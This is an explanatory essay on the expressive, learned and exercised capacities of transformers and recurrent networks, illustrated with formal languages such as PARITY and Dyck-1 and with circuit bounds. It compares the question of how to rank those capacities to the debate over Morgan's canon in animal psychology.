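# What a neural network could represent and what it learns: which capacity should rank its abilities

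## Three senses of what a neural network can do

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, its designers choose an architecture, which consists of the network's parts, the connections between them and the way an input flows through them. Training then sets the weights. A claim that a network "can" do something therefore has at least three readings. It may be about the architecture with the best possible weights, the network that a particular training run produced, or the calculation that this trained network carries out when it answers a particular question. Evidence for the claim on one reading does not automatically support it on another.

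Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent. The weights start at random values, called the seed. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that after training, the weights stay fixed while the network is in use. The procedure accepts any weights that give a low error on the examples, whatever method of solution they implement.

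The two architectures that matter here, recurrent networks and transformers, read a string of symbols differently. A recurrent network takes one symbol at a time. Its memory is a fixed-length list of numbers, and at each step it computes a new memory from the old one and the current symbol: $h_t = G(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the memory afterwards. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, works on all positions at once. It turns each symbol into a list of numbers, adds a code for the symbol's position, and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position an average of the information at other positions, weighted according to what those positions contain. A small network then processes the result at each position separately. In transformers that generate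 text, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

*Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) compares how transformers and recurrent networks store information. For a string of N symbols, a transformer maintains N lists of numbers, while a recurrent network has to carry everything forward in one memory of fixed size. But a recurrent network has the advantage of performing one more step for each extra symbol, whereas a transformer applies the same number of layers regardless of the string's length.

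### Three tasks on strings

Theorists use formal languages to separate the three senses, because in translation and conversation nobody can state the correct answer for every possible input. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) give the standard definitions in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a formal language is a finite or infinite set of strings. A recognizer is any device that accepts or rejects strings, and the language it recognizes is the set of strings it accepts. A neural network is a recognizer if its last layer outputs a probability and one half or more counts as acceptance.

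PARITY is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, so 0110 belongs to the language and 0111 does not. (Some papers, including the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), use an odd number instead, which swaps the two answers.) MAJORITY is the task of deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, so 11010 belongs and 1100, a tie, does not. Dyck-1 is the language of correctly matched strings of one kind of bracket. A string belongs if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. "(())" and "()()" belong. "(()" fails the first condition, and "())(" fails the second because its third bracket closes one that was never opened.

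The Chomsky hierarchy, which Noam Chomsky proposed in the 1950s, sorts formal languages by the kind of grammar that generates them. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are regular, context-free, context-sensitive and recursively enumerable, and each level includes those below it. PARITY is regular, while MAJORITY and Dyck-1 are context-free but not regular.

A language is regular if a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can recognize it. PARITY needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". No fixed number is enough for Dyck-1. Suppose a machine with ten states reads between zero and ten opening brackets. There are eleven possible counts, so two of them must leave the machine in the same state. The machine will then accept both strings or reject both, whatever closing brackets follow, even though some run of closing brackets balances one and not the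 other. The same argument applies to MAJORITY, with surplus 1s in place of open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe Dyck-1 with the single rule that a matched string is either empty or has the form "(S)S", where each S is itself a matched string.

Kolaitis and Sengupta caution against reading the hierarchy as a scale of difficulty for transformers. The hierarchy suits machines that move from state to state, one symbol after another, but a transformer runs a fixed number of parallel stages. They prefer to compare transformers with circuits, which are layered arrangements of logic gates.

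### Bracket matching, three ways

A person can set a transformer's weights by hand, without training, so that they correctly classify every string of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, however long it is. The construction codes each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and attention weights all positions up to the current one equally. At position t, the result is the running balance (opening brackets minus closing brackets) divided by t. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes this step in its account of an earlier hand-written algorithm, and *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) refers to a running-balance construction for Dyck-1.

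| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())", running balance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "(())", balance divided by position | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "())(", running balance | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "())(", balance divided by position | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |

Both strings end at zero, so the final balance alone cannot distinguish them. The small network at each position turns positive values into zero and reverses the sign of negative ones, so its output is above zero only where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. For "())(", this happens at position 3, where the output is 1/3. A second layer averages these outputs over the whole string, which gives 1/12 for "())(" and zero for "(())". The network accepts a string if this average and the final balance are both zero.

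*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, including worked examples for bracket languages. An architecture's expressive capacity is the set of functions it can compute under at least one setting of its weights, so these recipes show that particular functions belong to that set. The same weights work for four brackets or four million, provided the arithmetic is precise enough to distinguish a very small fraction from zero. Strobl and colleagues report that theorists commonly allow for this by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

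Training may not find those weights, or any others that do the same job. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, one to three layers deep, on a million strings of at most 40 brackets. Half of the strings were correctly matched, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. No string had equal numbers in an invalid order, such as "())(". Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the two kinds used in training. The researchers then tested the networks on a thousand strings of the withheld kind, and the networks fell into groups. Some rejected these strings, as bracket matching requires. Others accepted them, as a rule that only compares the two totals would. A small group accepted only strings that began with an opening bracket.

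The rule a network learned depended on its number of layers, its seed, and weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. One-layer networks never learned to match brackets, but networks with two or three layers could learn either rule. Li and colleagues had built the training set to fit both rules, so no example in it could have corrected the networks that compared totals, and it would be unfair to call them failures of training. Learned capacity is what a network does reliably, including on inputs unlike its training examples, after a stated training procedure on stated data. A claim about it has to name those conditions, because adding a few thousand strings like "())(" to the training set might change what the same architecture learns.

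Expressive capacity is necessary for learned capacity but does not guarantee it. No network can learn a task that its architecture cannot represent, as Bhattamishra observes, but a task may have a compact solution that the usual training methods never reach, and the solution's existence does not show how many examples the search would take. Butoi and colleagues complain that proofs about expressive capacity typically do not address whether training can reach the solutions they describe.

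When a trained network accepts the string "(())", the exercised process is whatever inside the network produced that verdict. It could be a running balance, or something like the design that *An Algebra of Transformers* takes from the cookbook and verifies for brackets nested at most two deep. That design first removes adjacent brackets that form "()", then pairs the nearest remaining brackets, and accepts if none are left over, all without keeping a balance. In "(())", it removes the inner pair and then matches the outer one. The network could also compare the totals of opening and closing brackets, or check only the first symbol, and all four processes would give the right verdict on this string.

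A network with fixed weights may still use different processes on different inputs. The first-symbol rule gets every matched string right but half of the unmatched training strings wrong, so a network that used it on familiar strings could not have scored 99 per cent on them. The networks in that group must have used the rule only on unfamiliar strings and done something else on familiar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that later training suppressed it only for the kinds of string included in that later training.

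### Lookup tables and longer strings

The crudest process is a lookup table. There are 2,046 bracket strings of one to ten symbols, and 64 of them are correctly matched. A system that stores those 64 and accepts only strings on its list will make no mistakes up to length ten. It accepts "(())" because that string is on the list, without counting or pairing any brackets. A system with a perfect score on short strings could therefore be using a table, a running balance, or one of many other processes.

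A table is recognizable by its size. There are more than 6.5 billion matched strings at length 40 alone, and a table for every length would have to be infinite. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) build their experiments in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* on this point. A large enough model may solve a task at any one length by memorizing a table, but a model of fixed size that solves it at every length has to capture the structure of the task. No experiment can cover every length, so they use length generalization as a stand-in, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. They trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. Theorists also have a reason to consider unlimited length. Strobl and colleagues point out that a maximum length makes every language finite, and many of the classes that theorists want to distinguish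 become the same. For example, Dyck-1 up to length ten is a regular language, because every finite language is regular.

Tests of length generalization are good at detecting lookup tables but less good at finer distinctions. A rule that only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets works the same way on four brackets as on four thousand, so it would pass any length test in which every incorrect string had unequal numbers of each. Test strings therefore need to be hard as well as long. Random strings are often too easy to reject, so Butoi and colleagues generate about half of their negative examples by making small random edits to correct strings. Even with better test strings, no score can distinguish two processes that give the same answer on every string.

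Failure on long strings is also harder to interpret than it looks. Altabaa and colleagues found that a transformer's position encoding strongly affects whether it handles longer inputs, and that different tasks call for different encodings. A network that fails at length 100 may have been using a general method at length 10, and may have failed because the longer input contained position codes that were absent from its training.

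### Higher and lower

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not attribute an animal's action to a higher psychological faculty if a lower one can explain it. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, write that this rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is still significant in debates about what animals think.

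Before ranking neural networks' abilities as higher or lower, we have to decide whether we are ranking their expressive capacity, their learned capacity or the process they exercise on a particular input. Two of the two-layer transformers that Li and colleagues trained had identical architectures, but one learned to match brackets and the other to compare totals. Their expressive capacity is therefore the same, while their learned capacities differ. Most people would probably rank matching brackets above comparing totals, though the Chomsky hierarchy doesn't support this, since both tasks are at its context-free level. Both networks accept "(())", but nobody can rank the processes they exercised on that input until someone finds out what those processes were.

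## What Morgan's canon compares

Morgan's canon compares the faculties that might have produced one particular action, whatever else the animal can do. Psychologists often cite it more broadly, as a warning against overrating animals. In the 1894 edition of *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan wrote that we may not treat an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" when a faculty lower on the psychological scale could account for it. A faculty is a mental power such as reason, and the word "exercise" limits the comparison to faculties used in the action, since having a faculty is different from using it. For example, a person who can do long multiplication may still answer "seven times eight" from memory.

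Morgan had doubts about the word "faculty" because it recalled an older psychology that divided the mind into separate powers, so he reworded his canon in the 1903 edition. Under the new wording, we may not interpret an animal's activity "in terms of higher psychological processes" if we can fairly interpret it in terms of processes lower on the scale of mental evolution. He added that the canon does not exclude a higher interpretation "if we already have independent evidence of the occurrence of these higher processes" in the same animal.

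The new wording drops "exercise", but Morgan is still comparing possible causes of something an animal did. A faculty can exist unused, but a process exists only while it is happening, so anyone who interprets an activity in terms of a process is already claiming that the process took place and produced the activity.

The word "occurrence" in the qualification commits Morgan to less. Evidence that a process occurs in an animal shows only that it has happened there at some time, not that it happened on the occasion in dispute. The evidence must also be independent, presumably of the disputed action, since otherwise a psychologist could use the higher interpretation as evidence for itself. So the qualification allows the higher interpretation without establishing that it is correct in the particular case. Morgan applies the same reasoning to people. He writes that we know our neighbours have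 both higher and lower motives, and that either kind may lie behind a given deed.

Morgan wanted to know which faculties animals have, and he used single actions as evidence. If we knew that an animal had both kinds of faculty, he thought, the scientific problem would be solved, and it would hardly matter which one the animal had used on a given day. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) traces this aim through Morgan's later chapters, where he concludes that animals probably do not reason. Morgan conceded that his argument would "fall to the ground" if anyone found good reason to reject the canon.

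### The dog at the gate

Morgan's dog Tony could open a latched gate by lifting the latch with his head. Someone who saw only the finished trick could explain it in two ways. Tony might have understood how the latch held the gate shut and worked out that raising it would let him through. Or he might have raised it by accident and gradually come to associate that movement of the head with getting out. Morgan called the understanding "reason" and the learning from experience "intelligence", which he ranked lower.

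Both processes end in the same movement, so watching Tony open the gate again would not help to decide between them. But Morgan had watched him learn the trick, and those observations favoured trial and error, so he had little need of the canon in this case. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich explain that he thought the question became tractable once an observer knew the whole history of the habit.

Morgan's first explanation of how newly hatched chicks peck was too low. Relying on experiments by Douglas Spalding, he had written that chicks hatch ready to perform complex activities, and he counted their accurate pecking as pure instinct, which ranks below intelligence. A letter from an amateur experimenter, T. Mann Jones, made him doubt this, and he raised some chicks in an incubator in his study, away from adult birds. They pecked almost immediately, but they seized food clumsily and improved with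 practice. They also had to taste nasty caterpillars before they learned to avoid them. If Morgan had always settled for the lowest available explanation, he would not have corrected his mistake.

### The chronometer and the kitchen clock

Morgan had a deeper worry about judging minds from behaviour, which he illustrated with an intelligent chronometer, a precise spring-driven timepiece, that wants to understand other timepieces. It can see their hands and hear them ticking, but it cannot open them. The only mechanism it knows is its own, through introspection, so it has to explain every other timepiece in terms of that mechanism.

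Some of its conclusions will be sound. It knows that it has a device to compensate for changes in temperature, so if another clock speeds up and slows down with the weather, it can infer that the other clock has no such device. But it will also assume that a mainspring drives every clock and a balance wheel regulates it. If the other clock uses falling weights and a pendulum, both assumptions will be wrong, and the movement of the hands need not reveal the error.

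Morgan then anticipates the objection that physiologists can examine animals' nervous systems, so the chronometer should be able to examine the works of other timepieces. He accepts this and lets the chronometer take other timepieces apart, though not itself. Some have works practically identical to one another and, the chronometer believes, to its own, so it infers that they have a similar psychology. Others have simpler and less finished versions of the same works, so it credits them with a less developed psychology of the same general kind. Finally it opens a kitchen clock, finds weights and a pendulum as well as cogwheels and chains, and declines to give an opinion.

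The identical chronometers stand for other people, the simpler ones for other vertebrates, and the kitchen clock for insects, molluscs and other animals whose nervous systems have a different plan. Morgan had no doubt that ants and bees learn from experience, but he thought their anatomy gave us too little basis for saying what their mental states are like, so he restricted his book to the higher vertebrates.

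In one version of the story, the chronometer sees only another clock's hands and tries to infer its mechanism. In the other, the clock is open, so the chronometer can see the mechanism and tries to infer the psychology that goes with it. Both inferences rely on the two clocks being built similarly, but the inference from the hands relies on this more. A person who credits a transformer with a humanlike method because it gives humanlike answers is making the same kind of inference as the chronometer that sees only the hands, although researchers can also examine the inside of a trained network.

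### Why Morgan favoured the lower process

Morgan's reason why a psychologist should lean towards the lower of two processes comes from evolution. He introduces it by comparing three ways to measure an animal's mind against a human one. On the "method of levels", a dog is like a person with the top faculties missing. On the "method of uniform reduction", it has every human faculty, each scaled down in the same proportion. On the "method of variation", each faculty can be larger or smaller than ours, so a dog might surpass us in the lowest faculty and fall short in the others by different amounts.

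Morgan expected variation to fit the facts best, because natural selection develops whatever is useful in an animal's particular way of life. He also allowed that the highest faculty might be reduced to zero. Higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so a species may not yet have developed a higher faculty, and we should not assume that it has without good reason.

This argument supports little more than caution, because the fact that a species may lack reason is no evidence that it does. Philosophers have generally thought the argument fatally flawed, and Elliott Sober published a critique of Morgan's reasoning in 1998. But Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find a better argument in Morgan. It rests on the assumptions that an organism with a higher mental faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new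 adaptive advantage.

The gate example shows how these assumptions might work together. Suppose trial and error is enough to explain how dogs learn to open gates. A dog that could reason would also be capable of trial and error, so reasoning would give it no new advantage at the gate. If faculties evolve only when they bring a new advantage, the fact that dogs open gates is no reason to think they evolved the ability to reason.

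This argument goes further than Morgan's plea for caution, but it is still limited. Dogs might have evolved reason because it helped them with something else, such as hunting, and a dog that had it could then use it at the gate. The 1903 qualification covers this case, since evidence from hunting would be independent evidence. The argument is stronger when the lower faculty can explain everything a species is known to do, because the higher one then seems to offer no advantage. Even then, the higher faculty could help without producing a new kind of action. A reasoning dog might get through an unfamiliar gate at the first attempt, where other dogs need twenty.

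Clatterbuck and Sober mainly aim to show where the argument belongs in Morgan's wider thinking, and they do not set out to defend the argument or the canon. Both assumptions are about evolved organisms, and whether similar assumptions hold for networks trained by gradient descent is a separate question.

### Is the canon a rule of parsimony?

Parsimony is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simplest explanation. According to Halina's encyclopedia entry *Morgan's Canon* (2026), this is now the dominant interpretation of the canon, although scholars disagree about whether Morgan intended it.

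Morgan raised simplicity as an objection to his own canon. It often seems simpler to say that an animal reasoned than to trace its behaviour to a complicated series of experiences. He agreed, but replied that simplicity "is no necessary criterion" of truth. A sudden rift in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado's canyon than long ages of erosion, but geologists do not accept it. Thomas concludes that Morgan did not intend a rule of parsimony. In Thomas's account, the misreading began early, and E. G. Boring's *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929) misled many animal psychologists by linking the canon to Ockham's razor.

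However, Morgan's reply does not quite settle the question. He added that the explanation in terms of reason is simple only if we assume a correspondingly complex mind, and that we should not assume one without evidence. Someone who favours the parsimony reading could answer that the canon is a rule for preferring simple minds rather than simple explanations.

That answer still needs a definition of simplicity, and the possible definitions conflict. Halina distinguishes the hypothesis with the fewest cognitive processes from the one with the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose humans and chimpanzees solve a problem in similar ways. If both inherited a sophisticated mechanism from a common ancestor, it had to evolve only once, whereas a separate, less sophisticated mechanism in chimpanzees would require a further change. Counting evolutionary changes can therefore favour the explanation that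 gives chimpanzees the more sophisticated mechanism.

Thomas gives an example in which evidence is a better guide than simplicity for choosing between two explanations. He and a colleague, Noble, had trained animals on an oddity task, in which the right choice is the item that differs from the rest. Successful animals might have acquired the concept of oddness, or they might have formed a "learning set", meaning that they had learned to use the result of their first try at each new problem to choose correctly from then on. By Thomas's count, the concept requires four components of memory and the learning set only three, so parsimony favours the learning set. But the explanations can be tested without counting components, because they predict different results. An animal with the concept should do better than chance on the first trial of a new problem, while a learning set helps only from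 the second trial onwards. Thomas and Noble found good evidence for the learning set and not for the concept.

### Four versions and an alternative

Much of the argument over the canon is hard to follow because people use the name for different rules. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick separates four versions, rejects them all, and proposes his own principle, evidentialism. The rules differ on what a researcher should do when a higher and a lower explanation both fit the evidence.

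| Principle | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|
| Prohibitive canon | Rule out the higher explanation, because no explanation of animal behaviour may refer to mental states |
| Conservative canon | Accept the lower explanation, at least for now |
| Restraining canon | Do not accept the higher explanation while the lower one remains available |
| Cautionary canon | Nothing specific, but remember that earlier researchers credited animals with too much |
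| Evidentialism | Accept neither explanation until the evidence favours one of them |

Morgan wavered on how much the canon requires. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich quote passages where he says only that we must not assume a higher faculty, and another where he says the canon makes it "imperative" to accept the lower explanation. They think his main purpose was to call for experiments.

The Prohibitive canon is the furthest from Morgan's text, which permits higher explanations when the evidence supports them. It became popular with behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour without reference to inner mental states. Fitzpatrick objects that it rules out such states in advance, when only research can establish whether animals have them. Even if mental states are unobservable, psychologists can accept them because of the effects they explain, as physicists do with unobservable particles. One example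 is a scrub jay's memory of what it stored, where and when.

Fitzpatrick objects that the Conservative canon turns a lack of evidence into a conclusion. If an experiment cannot distinguish association from reasoning, the obvious response is to remain neutral. Anyone who worries that researchers will credit animals with too much should also worry that they will credit them with too little, which a standing preference for lower explanations makes more likely. That preference might also discourage discoveries. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees communicate the location of food by dancing, and throughout that time a lower explanation was available, that bees simply follow the scent of returning foragers.

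Defenders of the Conservative canon reply that the lower explanation starts out more probable, so it remains more probable when the experimental evidence supports both explanations equally. Sara Shettleworth argues that we already know simple processes such as habituation and conditioning are widespread among animals, while sophisticated ones are likely to be rarer. Peter Carruthers makes a similar argument about metacognition, the ability to think about one's own mental states, which is demanding and depends on ordinary first-order thinking.

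Fitzpatrick accepts that this can be right in particular cases, and agrees that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition, but he denies that it justifies a general rule. Nobody yet knows how common metacognition is, and it is surely more likely in a chimpanzee, which is closely related to us. He also cites Randy Gallistel's argument that traditional models of association fail to explain even standard conditioning experiments. If Gallistel is right, the default explanation has been accepted too easily.

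The Restraining canon is more modest, and Fitzpatrick suspects that many supporters of the Conservative canon really mean this one. Karin-D'Arcy defends it in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology* (2005), arguing that it forces researchers to design better experiments. Fitzpatrick asks why only researchers who favour higher explanations should face this pressure. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that conditioning explained all animal behaviour, and they needed better experiments too. He has the same objection to the Cautionary canon, which reminds students about only one kind of error. Under evidentialism, a researcher should not endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence gives some reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

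One possible answer is that a field can get things right even if individual researchers are not neutral. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* contends that comparative psychology gains most from competition between principles with opposite biases, some toward attributing humanlike traits to animals and others, like the canon, toward denying them, so individual researchers can follow their own hunches. Halina suggests a narrower role for the canon. If a species is known to learn by association, researchers should rule out associative learning as the explanation before they infer anything more sophisticated.

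Halina's proposal is close to evidentialism. Fitzpatrick counts as evidence anything that bears on an explanation, including an animal's brain, its way of life and its close relatives, so he too can favour association in a species that is known to rely on it. Likewise, if the assumptions in Clatterbuck and Sober's argument are true of a species, they are evidence for the lower explanation, and an evidentialist should take them into account. It is still disputed whether such background knowledge favours lower explanations regularly enough to make a general rule worthwhile.

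### What comparative psychologists think

The critics' case depends partly on how researchers use the canon, and Halina notes that few systematic studies have examined this. In one such study, *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (2025), Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon, parsimony, and the distinction between explanations based on association and those based on cognition.

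Halina, one of the researchers, describes the study as qualitative and says that some of its results differ from claims in the published literature. In particular, scientists do not appear to think that the canon separates associative from cognitive explanations. This is evidence against the idea that the Prohibitive canon still has many followers, which Fitzpatrick also doubts. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the journal that published the survey, reports that researchers still value the canon but use it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past, though a single survey is weak evidence of a change over time.

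In an earlier survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70 per cent of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments on animal cognition. But many of those who added written comments said that the canon is ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly, and most of its defenders were really defending an associated principle, such as parsimony. Two researchers who both cite the canon may therefore disagree about what it requires, and the survey recommends that they explain why they favour one hypothesis over another.

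## Proofs about what an architecture can represent

An architecture has a complete mathematical definition, so theorists can prove facts about its expressive capacity before anyone trains a network. Most of these proofs are either constructions, which give weights that solve a task at every input length, or upper bounds, which show that no such weights exist.

Let $T_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$, and let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for the string $x$. A construction establishes that

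$$\exists \theta \;\; \forall n \;\; \forall x \in \{0,1\}^n : \; T_\theta(x) = f(x)$$

In words, there are weights that give the right answer for every length $n$ and every string of $n$ bits. An upper bound leads to the opposite conclusion:

$$\forall \theta \;\; \exists n \;\; \exists x \in \{0,1\}^n : \; T_\theta(x) \neq f(x)$$

The network gets at least one string wrong whatever its weights are. Each statement is the negation of the other, so exactly one is true for any given architecture and task. Neither depends on training data, a seed or gradient descent. The symbol $\theta$ covers every setting of the weights, including settings that no training run would reach.

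The claim would be much weaker if "for every length" came before "there are weights", because each length could then have its own network. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, point out that a large enough feed-forward network, which has neither attention nor memory, can compute any function of $n$ bits. The obvious design grows exponentially with $n$, like a lookup table.

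### A transformer that computes PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, define PARITY as the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. It is a demanding test because flipping any bit reverses the answer. They built a two-layer transformer by hand that solves it at every length, giving a positive output for odd and a negative output for even.

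Given the string 0110, the network puts a marker in front, where it will read off the answer. This makes five positions, numbered 0 to 4. Each position has a two-part code. The first part is the position number divided by the number of positions, which gives 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. The second is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

In the first layer, attention gives all five positions equal weight. Two of the five symbols are 1s, so every position receives an average of 2/5. Each position also receives 1/5, the average of a signal that is 1 at the marker and 0 elsewhere.

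The small network at each position then checks whether the position's own number equals the number of 1s. If $k$ is the number of 1s, $i$ the position and $n$ the number of positions, it computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\max(0,\,k-i-1) \;-\; 2\max(0,\,k-i) \;+\; \max(0,\,k-i+1)\Big]$$

For 0110, $k$ is 2. At position 1 the bracket is 0 − 2 + 2, which is 0, and at position 2 it is 0 − 0 + 1, which is 1. The result is 1/5 at position 2 and 0 everywhere else, so the network has converted a count into a position.

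The second layer determines whether that place is odd or even. It has two attention mechanisms, called heads, that work side by side, one favouring odd positions and the other even ones. Suppose a favoured position gets four times the weight of any other. Each head takes a weighted average of the flag over all five positions, and the network subtracts the even head's result from the odd head's. For 0110 this gives 1/5 × (1/11 − 2/7), or about −0.039, which is negative, so the answer is "even".

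| | 0110 | 0111 |
|---|---|---|
| Average from the first layer | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Position of the flag | 2 | 3 |
| Odd head's weight on the flag | 1/11 | 4/11 |
| Even head's weight on the flag | 2/7 | 1/14 |
| Difference, times the flag's height | −0.039 | 0.058 |
| Output probability of "odd" | 49.0% | 51.5% |

The transformer gets the total in one step and then looks up whether it is odd, without keeping a running parity as the two-state automaton for PARITY does.

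Both answers in the table are correct but close to 50 per cent, and they get closer as strings grow. The flag's height is $1/n$, and the share of attention on any one position is also roughly $1/n$, so the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. With the four-to-one preference and an even number of positions, the margin is exactly $1.2/n^2$. At 1,000 positions, the network gives an odd string a probability of about 50.00003 per cent. Chiang and Cholak's implementation still made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits. But a computer that stores the output as a standard 32-bit number would round every answer to exactly one half once strings reach a certain length, which is below 5,000 positions.

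Michael Hahn had shown in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes a transformer's output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, which implies that the margin shrinks as inputs get longer. Layer normalization, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, can restore the margin, but only if designers leave out the small constant normally added for numerical stability. Chiang and Cholak therefore separate three questions: whether a network can recognize a language, whether it can do so confidently, and whether it can learn to do so. On the third question, they could not get a transformer to learn PARITY.

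### Why one layer is not enough

Chiang and Cholak's design has two layers, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that one layer is not enough. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change a function's output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For PARITY on $n$ bits this is $n$, the highest possible value. MAJORITY is much less sensitive. On three bits, no single flip changes its answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six strings, so its average sensitivity is 12/8, or 1.5.

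With a single layer, only the calculation at the last position affects the answer. Each head's output there is a ratio of weighted sums of the input bits. The rest of the calculation uses a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, regardless of the string's length, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A 2014 theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of such signs to about $\sqrt{n}$, up to factors that are powers of $\log n$. PARITY's average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, so no one-layer transformer can compute it on long enough strings. MAJORITY's average sensitivity grows like $\sqrt{n}$, and one layer can compute it by checking whether the average of the bits is above one half.

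This upper bound is unusually strong because it holds for any position code and any numerical precision, and it does not depend on a conjecture.

### Attention and position codes

Other upper bounds depend heavily on how theorists model attention. Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every position some weight. Many proofs replace it with hard attention, which is easier to analyse. In unique hard attention, each head copies from the one position with the highest score. In average-hard attention, positions that tie for the highest score share the weight equally.

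Hahn proved that no transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers can compute PARITY. Hao and colleagues extended this in 2022 by showing that such transformers compute only functions in AC0, a class that contains neither PARITY nor MAJORITY. Transformers with soft attention can compute both, because a head that averages over the whole string can measure the proportion of 1s.

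Researchers had seen transformers struggle to learn PARITY, and the hard-attention proofs seemed to explain why. Chiang and Cholak's construction undermines that explanation because it uses soft attention. One could object that their position code is unusual because it divides by the string's length, which a text-generating transformer does not know while reading. Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe later constructions that address this objection in stages.

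| Construction | Layers | Attention | Position code | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Soft | Depends on the string's length | Every position sees the whole string |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) | 3 | Soft | Independent of length, with no stated limit on its size | Every position sees the whole string |
| *The Transformer Cookbook* | 2 | Average-hard | None, apart from a start marker | Layer normalization without the stabilizing constant |
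| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Soft | Independent of length, with polynomial growth | None of these |

The four-layer design also keeps a wide margin on long strings. It concentrates nearly all of one head's attention on the position whose number matches the count of 1s, then reads off +1 or −1 there. To make attention that sharp, it uses position codes that include the tenth power of the position number, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. Hahn's prediction of a shrinking margin does not apply to codes that grow this fast. Failure at PARITY therefore can't be blamed on the architecture, although nobody would expect training to find such codes by chance.

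### The TC0 bound

Sensitivity arguments are difficult to extend to deeper transformers, so theorists compare those transformers with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by a family of circuits, one for each input length, whose depth stays below a fixed limit and whose size grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Theorists usually also require that one fast procedure can describe the circuits for all lengths, so that nobody can build unrelated answers into each circuit.

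Every function that a transformer computes in a single pass is in TC⁰. Chiang's *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves this one arithmetic operation at a time. Circuits of fixed depth can add $n$ numbers, multiply, divide and compare. They can also approximate the exponentials in soft attention, using the first terms of a series. A transformer with a fixed number of layers chains a fixed number of these operations, so the whole circuit also has fixed depth.

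Earlier proofs assumed that the number of bits in each stored number grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, which left open whether greater precision would let a transformer exceed the bound. Chiang showed that the bound holds even if the number of bits grows as fast as any fixed power of the length.

PARITY, MAJORITY and Dyck-1 are all in TC0, so the bound excludes none of them. What it excludes depends on NC1, a class that contains TC0 and whose circuits have two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the difference between the two classes as widely believed but unproved, and Altabaa and colleagues still treated it as a conjecture in October 2026. That could change soon, because AI systems have been proving other long-standing conjectures in the field, such as VP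 ≠ VNP, one of the results in Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

If the classes differ, no transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC1 in a single pass at every input length. One of these problems is working out whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true. Chiang contrasts this with checking that a formula's brackets match, which transformers can do.

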